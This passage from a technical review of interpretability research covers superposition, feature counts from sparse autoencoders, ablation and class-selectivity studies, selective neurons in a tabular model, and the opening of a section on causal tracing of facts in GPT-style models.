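In a larger model with 400 equally important features and 30 units, dimensionalities clustered at a few such fractions. Features arranged in a triangle had a dimensionality of 2/3, and those in a tetrahedron had 3/4. Some groups combined two shapes in perpendicular spaces. For example, a pentagon combined with a pair of features pointing in opposite directions fits seven features into three dimensions, with 2/5 for each feature in the pentagon and 1/2 for each in the pair. Elhage and colleagues suspect that such neat geometry is partly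 a peculiarity of the toy model.

Dimensionality measures how much a feature overlaps with other features, not how many units represent it. Rotating all the feature directions together can change the number of units but leaves every $D_i$ unchanged.

### Which features share

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, call the same quantity capacity and treat it as a limited resource that features share. No feature can have a capacity above 1, and the total can't exceed the number of dimensions. At the minimum of the loss, a small increase in capacity would reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature with a capacity between 0 and 1. A feature gets a full dimension if the same increase would still reduce the loss by more than this at a capacity of 1, and gets no capacity if it would reduce the loss by less even at a capacity of 0.

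Dividing capacity among features in fractional shares is best when each extra bit of capacity helps a feature less than the one before. If each extra bit helps more, the best allocation represents each feature fully or not at all. Scherlis and colleagues worked this out for a network that must compute a weighted sum of squared features with too few squaring units. They found that features share capacity only if their kurtosis is above 3. Kurtosis is high when a variable's variation comes mostly from rare, large values. For a feature that is active with probability $p$, and uniformly distributed over a range centred at zero when active, the kurtosis is $1.8/p$, so sharing can begin only when features are inactive more than 40% of the time.

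A feature gets a full dimension when its importance reaches a threshold $\lambda$. At $p = 0.1$, where the kurtosis is 18, features with importance between $0.12\lambda$ and $\lambda$ share dimensions, and the model does not represent features below $0.12\lambda$. The range for sharing is wider when features are sparser.

A feature's importance and sparsity determine how much space it gets, while its correlations with other features influence which of them it shares that space with. In Elhage and colleagues' models, features that always occurred together tended to get perpendicular directions, since any overlap would cause errors every time they occurred. Features that never occurred together tended to get opposite directions. Similarly, the four colours in Thorpe's coloured shapes can share units because each object has only one colour. When the models had too little space to represent two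 correlated features separately, they merged them into a single direction for their average.

The architecture also affects how many features each unit mixes. Scherlis and colleagues proved that when a layer uses all its capacity, its features fall into blocks, and each feature overlaps only with others in its own block. Elhage and colleagues' model forms many small blocks, so a suitable rotation could give units that each mix only a few features. The squaring model puts all its shared features in one large block, where every unit mixes many features whatever the rotation.

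### Counting features with a sparse autoencoder

All of this requires knowing $W$, and therefore the true features. For a trained network, Bereska and colleagues estimate the features with a sparse autoencoder. It takes a layer's activation vector $x$ and computes a longer list of non-negative numbers $z$, most of them 0. It then rebuilds $x$ as $\sum_i z_i d_i$, a weighted sum of learned directions. Its training minimises

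$$\lVert x - x'\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|,$$

where $x'$ is the rebuilt vector and the penalty $\lambda$ discourages using many directions at once. If the layer really is a sum of a few active features, the learned directions should resemble the columns of $W$.

To count features, Bereska and colleagues add up each dictionary feature's activation over many inputs and divide by the total for all features. These shares $p_i$ give the effective number of features, $F = e^{H(p)}$. Their measure of superposition is $F/N$, where $N$ is the number of units. Rarely active features add little to $F$, so $F$ is usually well below the number of dictionary entries in use.

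They tested the method on 100 toy models that represented 20 features with five units, at sparsities from almost 0 to almost 1. For each model, they trained an autoencoder with 40 directions on the five units' activations. The scores correlated at 0.94 with reference values calculated from the toy models' weights. A simpler score, based on the size of the weights, worked on the toy models but failed on the autoencoders, giving values of 0.1 to 0.7 where 1 to 4 was correct. The correlation is good evidence that the method ranks layers correctly, but weaker evidence that its counts are accurate, because scores that were always double the correct value would correlate perfectly.

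The count $F$ also depends on the autoencoder's settings. For a network with 64 hidden units trained on three parity problems, Bereska and colleagues varied the dictionary from half to 16 times the layer's width. With a penalty of 0.1 or more, $F$ levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a penalty of 0.01, it kept rising because the autoencoder split single features into finer and finer ones. A penalty of 10 suppressed features altogether. They therefore recommend comparing layers under identical settings instead of trusting absolute counts.

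The same autoencoder settings may still affect two layers differently if their activations differ in size. Doubling every activation quadruples the squared error but only doubles the penalty term, which has the same effect as halving $\lambda$. A training method that enlarges activations could therefore raise $F$ without adding features. Rescaling each layer's activations to a common size before training the autoencoder would prevent this.

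### Does a layer need F units?

Bereska and colleagues interpret $F$ as the minimum number of neurons that could encode the features without interference, citing Shannon's source coding theorem. On this interpretation, a layer must lose information once $F/N$ exceeds 1. The theorem doesn't support that conclusion. It gives the average number of bits needed per symbol when symbols occur with probabilities $p_i$, and $e^{H}$ is the effective size of the alphabet. Identifying one of 1,000 equally likely features takes about 10 bits, which ten binary units can hold.

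To store features without interference, a layer needs a perpendicular direction for each one, and therefore at least as many units as features, however rarely some of them occur. Suppose one feature accounts for 90% of the activation and nine others split the rest equally. Then $F$ is 1.7, and a layer with two units scores 0.86, which would count as no superposition even though ten directions can't all be perpendicular in two dimensions.

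Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, apply source coding more directly. For features that are zero with probability $S$ and otherwise carry $H$ bits each, an optimal code needs

$$R = 1 - S + \frac{-S\log_2 S - (1-S)\log_2(1-S)}{H}$$

units per feature, if a unit also holds $H$ bits. The fraction is the cost of recording which features are active, and $1-S$ is the cost of their values. A thousand features, each active 1% of the time with 32-bit values, would need 12.5 units, whereas $F$ would be 1,000. Marshall and Kirchner report that the toy models of Elhage and colleagues follow this formula fairly closely, apart from the ranges where features stick at a whole or half dimension. An optimal code can be extremely hard to decode, though, and they construct a task for which no efficient decoder exists under standard cryptographic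 assumptions.

A network has to recover its own features with something simpler, so the more useful limit is the one for weighted sums followed by a ReLU. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (August 2026), Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues prove when this kind of readout can identify exactly which features are active. Their example of the difficulty is three colours stored in two units, in directions 120 degrees apart. A dark red produces the same activations as a salmon pink that mixes all three colours. The activations identify the colour only if at most two of the three can be present at once.

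For their theorems, they simplify each feature to on or off. A short calculation shows where the limits come from. Suppose every direction has length 1 and no two overlap by more than $\mu$. With $k$ features on, the reading for an absent feature is at most $k\mu$, and the reading for a present one is at least $1-(k-1)\mu$. A single threshold separates them if

$$k < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right).$$

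When a layer has many more features than units, the smallest possible overlap between features is about $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of units. For 10,000 units, that is 0.01. If a layer reached this minimum, any 50 active features could be identified without error, even if the layer stored far more than 10,000 features.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove a limit of the same order, $\sqrt{d}$, for directions that are spaced as evenly as possible, and a slightly lower one for random directions. These limits cover the worst case, in which all the overlaps have the same sign. If the active features are a random selection, positive and negative overlaps partly cancel, and the reader can handle on the order of $d/\log n$ active features, where $n$ is the total number of features. So whether a layer loses information about which features are present depends on how many are active at once.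 $F/N$ indicates how crowded a layer is, but a value of 1 is not a threshold.

It is also easier to show that a network stores features in superposition and reads them back than to show that it computes with them. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to take the absolute value of sparse inputs and found some superposition in the units that did the computing. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* examines another toy model, which seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with only 50 neurons. Its advantage came from unintended mixing of the inputs in the training targets and vanished when the researchers removed the mixing.

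### Feature counts in trained networks

Bereska and colleagues used existing autoencoders, with 32,768 directions per layer, to count the effective features in Pythia-70M. The count rose in the early layers, fell in the middle, rose again and fell at the end. MLPs had the most effective features and attention had the fewest.

The paper gives two different feature counts for the MLP with the highest count. In the text, the entropy formula reduces 21,000 active dictionary features to 5,600. In a figure caption, the count is 10,000, or 20 times the number of neurons, and the text repeats this ratio. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The 5,600 figure is the better value to use because it is the only one with a stated derivation from the formula. It gives about 11 effective features per neuron.

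The "units" here are the 512 entries of the vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream. The same MLP has 2,048 neurons in the sense Gurnee and colleagues use. Dividing 5,600 by 2,048 gives 2.7, so the ratio depends heavily on what counts as a neuron.

Networks that carry out simple algorithms had much less superposition. Bereska and colleagues used transformers that the program Tracr had compiled from written instructions for reversing or sorting a short sequence, and trained others on the same tasks. They then compressed the networks into fewer and fewer dimensions. The feature count settled at about 12 for reversal and 10 for sorting, and further compression ruined performance without raising $F/N$ above 1. This is probably because a sequence operation uses most of its features on every input, so overlaps would cause constant errors.

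They also tracked $F$ during grokking, in a network learning addition modulo 53. $F$ dropped sharply when the network began to answer new sums correctly, which would fit a switch from many memorised answers to a compact rule. This result came from one training run, so the timing needs to be checked in more runs.

### Dropout and redundancy

Dropout favours storing features redundantly. Marshall and Kirchner treat it as a noisy channel that erases a fraction $D$ of the units in every layer. A dense code with no redundancy loses a fraction $D$ of its remaining information at each layer, so only $(1-D)^L$ remains after $L$ layers. An error-correcting code gives up some capacity at the start but can restore the missing part at each layer, so about $1-D$ of the original capacity remains after the last layer. With 20% dropout and ten layers, the dense code would keep about 11% and the error-correcting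 code about 80%.

In one experiment, a deep network was trained to preserve its input under dropout. The estimated mutual information between the input and each layer did not decay exponentially across layers, which suggests that the network had learned some form of error correction. The experiment did not identify the error-correcting code.

One way to look for redundancy in larger networks is to plot the variances of a layer's principal components from largest to smallest. If units repeat one another, a few components hold nearly all the variance and the curve falls steeply. In an image autoencoder, higher dropout generally made the curve steeper. Among the four test codes, the curve reveals the copied code, which has all its variance in one component, but it can't distinguish the local code from the parity code because both have four equal components. A steep curve can also come from the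 data, because natural images have one before any network processes them.

Bereska and colleagues found that dropout reduced superposition in small networks trained on the parity problems. Raising the dropout rate from 0 to 0.9 reduced $F$ by up to half, and the largest reductions were in the narrowest networks. Dropout might be expected to increase superposition, because it adds redundancy by making each unit take part in more features.

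The two results are compatible because mixed units alone don't establish superposition. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* points out that superposition requires more features than dimensions. If each feature is spread over several units to protect against losing one, fewer features fit in the layer, but the units can still be thoroughly mixed. This would also explain how dropout could increase smearedness in Sardar and colleagues' digit classifiers while reducing the feature count here.

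However, accuracy fell along with the count. A network that has failed to learn part of a task will have fewer features for it, with or without redundancy. Comparing networks that reached the same accuracy at different dropout rates would separate the two explanations.

### Adversarial training

Superposition might also make networks easier to fool. In a toy model without it, the output for a feature depends only on that feature. When feature directions overlap, the output also depends slightly on many other features, so an attacker can shift it by changing each of them a little. Elhage and colleagues attacked their models with the best small perturbation they could calculate and found that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition increased, closely following the number of features per dimension. Training the models on attacked inputs reduced superposition, but removing it completely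 required attacks 80% as large as the inputs.

If the same mechanism operates in ordinary networks, adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to fool it, should always lower $F$. Bereska and colleagues tested this on image classifiers of several designs and found that adversarial training lowered $F$ in some cases and raised it in others, depending on the task and the network.

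| Setting | Change in effective features under adversarial training |
|---|---|
| Two classes | Up to twice as many |
| Three classes | Rise with weak attacks, fall with strong ones |
| Ten classes | Up to 60% fewer |
| One hidden layer, 8 units | Fewer at every number of classes |
| One hidden layer, 512 units | More, even with ten classes |
| ResNet-18, early layers | Up to 50% fewer |
| ResNet-18, late layers | Up to four times as many |

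The rows for two to ten classes describe the general pattern in digit and clothing images. The clothing images are harder to classify, and they shifted the results towards fewer features. In ResNet-18, a deeper network for colour photographs, the growth in late layers disappeared when the network was a quarter of its usual width. Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist attacks, while a network short of capacity drops features that attackers can exploit.

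They couldn't explain some exceptions, including some two-class networks with fewer features than three-class ones. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that robustness always requires less superposition. They provide less evidence about whether overlap makes a network vulnerable, because the attacker in the toy model exploits overlaps between particular directions, and a wide layer can gain features without increasing those overlaps much. Measuring the overlaps between dictionary directions before and after adversarial training would be a more direct test.

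### How many units a direction uses

$F$ counts the features in a layer but doesn't measure how widely each one is spread. In the copied test code, the four units always have the same value, so their activity lies along one direction and an ideal autoencoder gives an $F$ of 1. This could wrongly suggest that the stored bit is concentrated, when it is in every unit. In both the local and parity codes, the units are independent coin flips, so no dictionary could distinguish the two codes.

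To measure one feature's spread, one can apply the effective number of units, $N_{\text{eff}}$, to its dictionary direction $d$. The share of unit $u$ is its squared entry divided by the sum of all the squared entries:

$$p_u = \frac{d_u^2}{\sum_v d_v^2}.$$

A random direction scores about $0.48N$, or roughly 250 in a layer of 512 units, so a feature is concentrated only if it scores well below that.

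The pentagon shows that a feature's $N_{\text{eff}}$ has little to do with its dimensionality. All five features have a dimensionality of 2/5, but if one corner lies along the first unit, that feature has an $N_{\text{eff}}$ of 1, its two neighbours have 1.4 and the other two have 1.9. Turning the pentagon changes the effective numbers but not the dimensionalities.

Elhage and colleagues studied how features line up with units by adding a ReLU to the narrow layer itself, which gives it a privileged basis. With ten features and five units, each unit held a single feature when features were active at least half the time. At 20% to 50%, three features kept their own units and another three shared the other two. When features were active at most 4% of the time, each used a different one of the ten possible pairs of units. Even in full superposition, features therefore had an effective number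 of about 2 out of a possible 5. However, the task gives the network no reason to use the extra ReLU, and the researchers doubt how far these patterns generalise.

For trained language models, the evidence is less direct. Arora and colleagues' circuits for verb agreement needed about as many neurons as autoencoder features, which would be surprising if each feature were spread over hundreds of neurons. Marshall and Kirchner had GPT-4 explain what activates single neurons in GPT-2 XL and what activates random weighted sums of a layer's neurons. They scored each explanation by how well another model could use it to predict new activations. Single neurons scored best in the early layers and worst about two-thirds of the way through the network, where the random sums scored best. How well features line up with units probably varies with depth as well as between features.

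All such measurements depend on whether the dictionary has found the right features. Bereska and colleagues write that a dictionary can fail by splitting one feature into several, merging several into one, missing some features, or including directions that the network never uses. If it split every feature into two equally active parts, $F$ would double even though the network had not changed. Some features may also not be single directions, since researchers have found that language models arrange certain concepts of time in a circle.

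Merging features also distorts their measured spread. If two features each have their own unit but usually occur together, the penalty favours one direction for both, because one activation of 1.4 can replace two activations of 1. That direction has an $N_{\text{eff}}$ of 2, although each feature is in only one unit.

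## Units selective for one concept, and what removing them shows

A unit can respond to a single feature and still contribute little to the network's output, because the next layer gives it small weights or because other units supply the same information. Most of the measures described so far capture the information a unit carries. To find out which information a network uses, researchers remove units (ablation) and record what the network can no longer do. In image classifiers, these measures and the ablation results seemed at first to contradict each other.

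### The class-selectivity index

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, scored units with an index borrowed from neuroscience. They average a unit's activation over the images of each class, then compare the highest class average, $\mu_{\max}$, with the average for all the other classes, $\mu_{\text{rest}}$:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}.$$

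Activations can't be negative after a ReLU, so the index lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 if the unit is equally active for every class and 1 if it is active for only one.

The index doesn't measure information, as Morcos and colleagues acknowledge. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation*, propose an alternative called KL selectivity. For each class $y$, it measures how far the unit's activity $T$ on that class departs from its overall activity, and it keeps the largest value:

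$$\max_y \, D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(T \mid y) \,\|\, P(T)\big).$$

The table compares the scores for a unit that is always on for some of ten equally common classes and always off for the rest.

| Unit is on for | Selectivity index | Mutual information (bits) | KL selectivity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 class | 1 | 0.47 | 3.32 |
| 2 classes | 0.80 | 0.72 | 2.32 |
| 5 classes | 0.38 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 classes | 0.06 | 0.47 | 3.32 |

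A unit that is off for exactly one class identifies that class as well as a unit that is on for it alone. The two information measures give both units the same score, but the index gives the first unit 0.06 and the second 1. The index also ignores the size of the activations, so a unit with very weak activations scores 1 if all its activity comes from one class.

### Cumulative ablation

Morcos and colleagues studied a digit classifier with two hidden layers, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer network for ImageNet. In the convolutional networks, they counted each filter's whole activation map as one unit. They ablated a unit by fixing its activation at 0. Fixing it at its average instead harmed performance more in the CIFAR-10 networks, so results depend partly on the replacement value.

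In single-unit ablation, researchers remove one unit, measure the effect and restore the unit before testing another. In cumulative ablation, they remove more and more units and plot accuracy against the number removed. Morcos and colleagues removed units in random order and found that accuracy fell faster in networks trained on shuffled labels than in networks trained on true ones. They measured accuracy on the training images, since a network can't generalise from random labels. They attribute the difference to memorising, which they say uses more of a network's capacity, so a randomly removed unit is more likely to be one the network needs.

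The same pattern appeared in networks trained without shuffled labels. Among 200 CIFAR-10 networks with the same design, the five that generalised best withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst. In another set of 192 networks, covering 96 training settings, the area under the ablation curve had a rank correlation of 0.91 with test accuracy. When the researchers used this area to choose among 48 settings, they picked the best one 13% of the time and one of the best five 83% of the time.

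Dropout gave limited protection against the removal of units. Networks trained with it on shuffled labels kept their accuracy until the fraction of units removed reached the dropout rate, then declined quickly. This fits the researchers' suggestion that such a network makes just enough copies of its information to withstand dropout during training. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations using their average and spread over a batch of examples, made networks more robust to removal. It also lowered the units' selectivity while raising their mutual information with the class. The table above shows that this combination is possible.

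Morcos and colleagues then removed units one at a time and compared the damage with each unit's selectivity. The rank correlation was 0.095 in the digit classifier and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 networks, where removing more selective units tended to do less damage. In the ImageNet network, removing selective units did no more damage than removing others. Mutual information was also generally a poor predictor of the damage. They concluded that highly selective units might even harm a network, and that methods that study networks through such units could be misleading.

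### What ablation finds in the test codes

The four test codes show how a selective unit can appear unimportant. Suppose a fixed reader outputs the value of unit 1 for the local code and the exclusive-or of all four units for the parity code. For the copied code and the noisy copies, it outputs 1 if at least two units are on. The table shows its average accuracy after setting randomly chosen units to 0.

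| Code | Index of each unit | None removed | 1 removed | 2 removed | 3 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 100% | 88% | 75% | 63% |
| Copied | 1 each | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Noisy copies | 0.5 each | 84% | 84% | 75% | 50% |
| Parity | 0 each | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Every unit in the copied code is perfectly selective, yet a decoder makes no mistakes when any one of them is removed. In the parity code, no unit is selective, but the decoder can only guess if it loses one. If a layer stored one feature as copies and another as parity, selectivity would have a perfect negative correlation with the damage caused by removing a single unit. Nobody has shown that the CIFAR-10 networks had this arrangement, but because it is possible, a negative correlation isn't evidence that selective units are useless.

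Averaging over random removal orders also hides the local code's structure. The average accuracy falls in a straight line, but in any single run accuracy stays at 100% until unit 1 is removed, then drops immediately to 50%.

The copied code fails after three removals because the reader requires at least two active units. The removal count is 4 because the remaining copy still carries the whole bit, and a retrained reader could recover it. Ablation therefore measures what this particular reader requires, whereas the removal count allows for any reader.

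Removing units in pairs can suggest redundancy that single removals miss. If two units hold copies of the same bit, removing either loses nothing but removing both loses 1 bit, more than the sum of the separate losses. In a two-unit parity code, removing either unit already loses the 1 bit, so removing both loses less than the sum. Amjad and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on digit networks in which removing a pair often did more damage than the two single removals combined, which suggests redundancy. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also attributes part of a network's resistance to damage to redundant units. It reports that some units mattered for most classes, others for particular classes and some for none.

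### Damage to one class

Average accuracy over many classes can hide a large loss in one of them. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the single-unit test on ResNet18 and AlexNet, an early convolutional network. They trained both networks on ImageNet, which has 1,000 object classes, and on Places, which has 365 scene classes, and measured accuracy separately for each class.

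One AlexNet unit responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy on Places only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Places has 365 classes, so a 23-point loss in one of them lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. Removing another unit, which responded to waterfalls, lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points.

In the last convolutional layer of the Places network, removing any single unit lowered overall accuracy by less than 1 percentage point, but more than half of the removals lowered accuracy on some class by more than 10 points. Random changes would also produce a loss in the worst of 365 classes, but they should have produced gains of about the same size in other classes, and Zhou and colleagues found only slight gains. The classes that lost accuracy also matched the images that activated the removed unit.

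Removing more selective units did less harm to overall accuracy, in line with Morcos and colleagues, but more harm to the class each unit affected most. Selectivity predicted this harm to a single class well, and the size of a unit's weights predicted both kinds of harm. The original finding about overall accuracy therefore holds up, but it doesn't show that selective units do nothing useful.

Zhou and colleagues also removed units cumulatively, at each step choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units lowered that class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing ten random units made almost no difference. Recognising a class depended on a fairly small group of units, although the network could usually still recognise the class without any one of them.

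### Comparing units in different layers

Amjad and colleagues suspected another problem with the original comparison, because units in different layers differ in more than their selectivity. They trained fully connected networks on handwritten digits, clothing images and CIFAR-10, with 35 to 50 random starts per setting. They recorded only whether each unit was on or off, ranked the units by entropy, mutual information or KL selectivity, and removed them in order from the top or the bottom of the ranking.

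The digit network had two hidden layers of 100 units. In the version trained with dropout, accuracy was 51 points lower after removing the 101 units with the lowest entropy than after removing 101 random units. Entropy was much lower in the first layer than in the second, so the ranking selected almost the whole first layer for removal, and the second layer received little input. The result therefore doesn't show that the least informative units were the most important.

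Ranking units within each layer, instead of across pooled layers, reversed the result. Compared with removing 80 first-layer units at random, removing the 80 with the least mutual information left accuracy 22 points higher, and removing the 80 with the most left it 47 points lower. In the second layer, the order hardly mattered, probably because many units there were redundant. A reversal between pooled and separate groups is called Simpson's paradox, and Amjad and colleagues advise against comparing these scores across layers.

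Simpson's paradox doesn't fully explain the earlier results, because Morcos and colleagues also checked the layers of their CIFAR-10 networks separately. They found a negative correlation in early layers and none in later ones. Their convolutional networks used batch normalisation, and Amjad and colleagues found little connection between information and importance in networks trained with both batch normalisation and dropout. The connection is clearest in fully connected ReLU networks without batch normalisation.

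Ordered ablation also gives rough versions of the reading and removal counts. In a CIFAR-10 network with 500 units in its fourth hidden layer, the top 100 units, ranked by individual information, were enough for full accuracy, but the researchers had to remove about the top 250 to stop the network from classifying. In a version with 250 units in that layer, the numbers were 30 and 70. A better choice of units might lower all four numbers, because the ranking doesn't account for how units work together.

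Treating each unit as either on or off caused at least one clear error. In one layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10, more than half the units had zero entropy and so appeared to carry no information, but removing them still reduced accuracy. Evidently these units were always on and the network was using their exact level of activity.

### Changing selectivity during training

Ablation can't show whether a network needed selective units in the first place, because the rest of the network has learned to rely on whatever units it has. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed selectivity during training. They added the average index of the network's units to the training loss:

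$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha \cdot \text{average selectivity}.$$

A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive one rewards it. The experiment excluded the output layer, whose units must be selective in a classifier, and used 20 trained networks for each value of $\alpha$. The table shows the effect of reducing selectivity. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

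| Network | Average selectivity | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.22 | Up 2 points, to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Divided by 2.5 | None |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Divided by about 20 | Down about 2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Divided by 5 | Down 0.5 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Divided by 10 | Down about 1 point |

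Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy even at the weakest setting. At the strongest setting, ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25%. The results were similar when the researchers applied the term only to the first three layers or only to the last three.

A network could lower the penalty by moving class selectivity from single units to combinations of units. To test for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the weighted sums of units with the highest selectivity. Stronger penalties generally lowered this maximum too, so the selectivity had not merely moved. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum changed little, so some selectivity probably did move to combinations of units there.

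These experiments are good evidence that image classifiers don't need units that respond to just one class. They are weaker evidence on whether networks need informative units, because the index can be close to 0 for a unit that identifies a class by switching off. Measuring mutual information in the penalised networks would show whether their units are still informative.

The costs and benefits of selectivity also depend on when and how one tests the network. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity matters during the first epochs. It also describes a follow-up in which Leavitt and Morcos found that promoting selectivity made networks harder to fool with adversarial images, while reducing it helped with natural distortions. Similarly, Sardar and colleagues found that digit classifiers with less smeared units resisted adversarial attacks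 better.

### Selective neurons in a model for tables

*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) looked for single-concept units in TabPFN, a pretrained model that makes predictions from tables of data. The model was given records from a hospital emergency department and used to predict four outcomes: death in hospital, transfer to intensive care within 12 hours, either of these, and admission to hospital. The concepts were diagnostic codes, such as those for transport accidents or congenital malformations.

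They took 192 activations from each of 12 layers, which makes $N = 2{,}304$ neurons. For each pair of a neuron and a concept, they calculated mutual information and then the share of all neurons, $p_{\text{tail}}$, that had at least as much information about the concept. From this they derived two scores:

$$\text{surprisal} = -\ln p_{\text{tail}}, \qquad \text{selectivity} = \frac{\text{surprisal for this concept}}{\text{sum of surprisals over all concepts}}.$$

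For each task, they looked for the pair with the best balance of the two.

| Task | Concept | Surprisal | Neuron's rank | Selectivity | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | Congenital malformations | 6.13 | 5th | 0.73 | 0.000002 |
| Admission | Transport accidents | 5.80 | 7th | 0.62 | 0.006 |
| Death in hospital | Transport accidents | 5.80 | 7th | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Death or intensive care | Transport accidents | 7.74 | 1st | 0.30 | 1.00 |

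Two of the four results were statistically significant. Knauer and Rodner describe the selectivity as moderate and say they found no true grandmother cells, since no neuron scored above 0.73.

Surprisal depends only on a neuron's rank. For any concept, the neuron with the most information has $p_{\text{tail}} = 1/N$ and a surprisal of $\ln 2{,}304 = 7.74$, whether it carries one bit or a thousandth of a bit, so even an untrained network would have neurons with the maximum score. The ranks in the table follow from the surprisals, and the neuron in the first row carried less information about congenital malformations than four others.

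Surprisal can't make a result significant either. With $C$ concepts, the combined p-value is

$$p = \min\big(2NC \cdot \min\left(p_{\text{tail}},\, (1-\text{selectivity})^{C-1}\right),\ 1\big).$$

Since $p_{\text{tail}}$ is at least $1/N$, its corrected value is at least $2C$, which is always above 1. Significance therefore depends entirely on selectivity, as Knauer and Rodner point out. Selectivity is calculated from ranks, and its test assumes that a neuron's scores for different diagnoses are independent. This assumption is doubtful for diagnostic codes, because many illnesses occur together and the codes form a hierarchy.

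Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner corrected most of these problems three months later in *ConceptTracer* (2026). They replaced surprisal with normalised mutual information, which they call saliency, and defined selectivity as a concept's share of a neuron's total saliency. They estimated chance levels by shuffling diagnoses among patients and recalculating both scores. Each shuffle kept a patient's diagnoses together, so the test accounted for codes that tend to occur in the same people. They also dropped codes with fewer than 100 cases.

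Fewer than 1% of neurons were significantly salient and selective. The best pairs involved depression, heart failure, cancers and several other conditions, but not congenital malformations or transport accidents. This casts some doubt on the January examples, but the follow-up also used a newer version of TabPFN with 24 layers, so the change of measure may not be the only reason for the different results.

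Selectivity depends on how many concepts the researchers include. A neuron equally related to all of them would score 0.04 with the 24 broadest codes and 0.003 with the 354 most detailed ones. The significant pairs therefore formed two clusters, with higher selectivity for broad codes. Comparing a neuron's selectivity for cancer in general with its selectivity for one type of cancer would therefore be misleading.

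### Information carried and information used

A permutation test can rule out chance, but a neuron may still respond to something that merely accompanies the concept. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, separate four claims that researchers often combine when they say that a neural response $r$ represents a feature $s$. The first three concern information, with $n$ standing for other features:

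$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{I(s;r)}{H(s)}, \quad \text{specificity} = \frac{I(s;r)}{H(r)}, \quad \text{invariance} = 1 - \frac{I(n;r \mid s)}{H(r \mid s)}.$$

Sensitivity is the share of the uncertainty about a feature that a unit's response removes. Specificity is the share of the variation in the response that the feature explains. A unit that is on only for the digit 3 has a specificity of 1 for digit class, because the class fully determines its activity. Its sensitivity is 0.14, because its activity doesn't distinguish between the other nine digits.

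Invariance measures whether other features still affect a unit's response once the feature of interest is known. Suppose a unit is on for patients over 60, half of all patients are over 60, and half have heart disease. If age group and diagnosis match for 75% of patients, the unit carries 0.19 bits about heart disease and could pass a permutation test. But its invariance to age is 0, because age explains all the variation that remains once the diagnosis is known. Among patients in the same age group, the unit carries no information about the diagnosis. The neurons in TabPFN could be similar, since the two studies compared them with diagnoses without holding age or other patient characteristics fixed.

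The fourth claim, functionality, is that later processing uses the information. Pohl and colleagues argue that this is a causal claim, so no measure of information can establish it alone. A response may carry information about both a stimulus and the resulting behaviour only because activity has spilled over from a neighbouring area that produces the behaviour. The best evidence comes from changing the response directly while keeping the stimulus and task the same. In monkeys, stimulating neurons that respond most strongly to one direction of motion shifted the animals' reports towards that direction.

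Ablation is such an intervention, and so were the knockouts that Hintze and Adami used to check relay information. If ablating a unit impairs the network, the network as trained depends on that unit, but if it causes no impairment, the network may just have a substitute. Neither TabPFN study reports removing the selective neurons. Researchers could test whether the model relies on them by removing them, separately and in groups, and measuring how its predictions change for patients with and without the diagnosis.

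In language models, removing one unit also has a different effect from removing a group. Leavitt and Morcos cite mixed results from removing a neuron that a 2017 study had found to track the sentiment of reviews. In the earlier examples, removing the French neuron barely affected Gurnee and colleagues' largest model, while Llama 3.1 depended on the whole circuit that Arora and colleagues found for verb agreement.

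## Locating and editing facts in language models

Someone who maintains a language model may want to correct one outdated fact without changing anything else. Experiments mostly suggest that methods for locating where a model stores a fact do not also show which weights to change to edit it.

### Causal tracing on one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed causal tracing to find where a model recalls a fact. They represent a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as ("the Space Needle", "is located in", "Seattle"). For each token in a prompt, the model has a hidden state, which is an activation vector in the residual stream that attention and MLPs add to at every layer.

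Tracing takes three runs of the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". In the clean run, the researcher records every hidden state. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) traces this fact in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, which gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 in the clean run. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the input vectors of the words "The Space Needle". The noise obscures the subject of the sentence, and the probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.

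The third run uses the same noise, but the researcher overwrites the hidden state at one token and one layer with its value from the clean run. The rest of the computation then continues normally. The tracing effect of that state is

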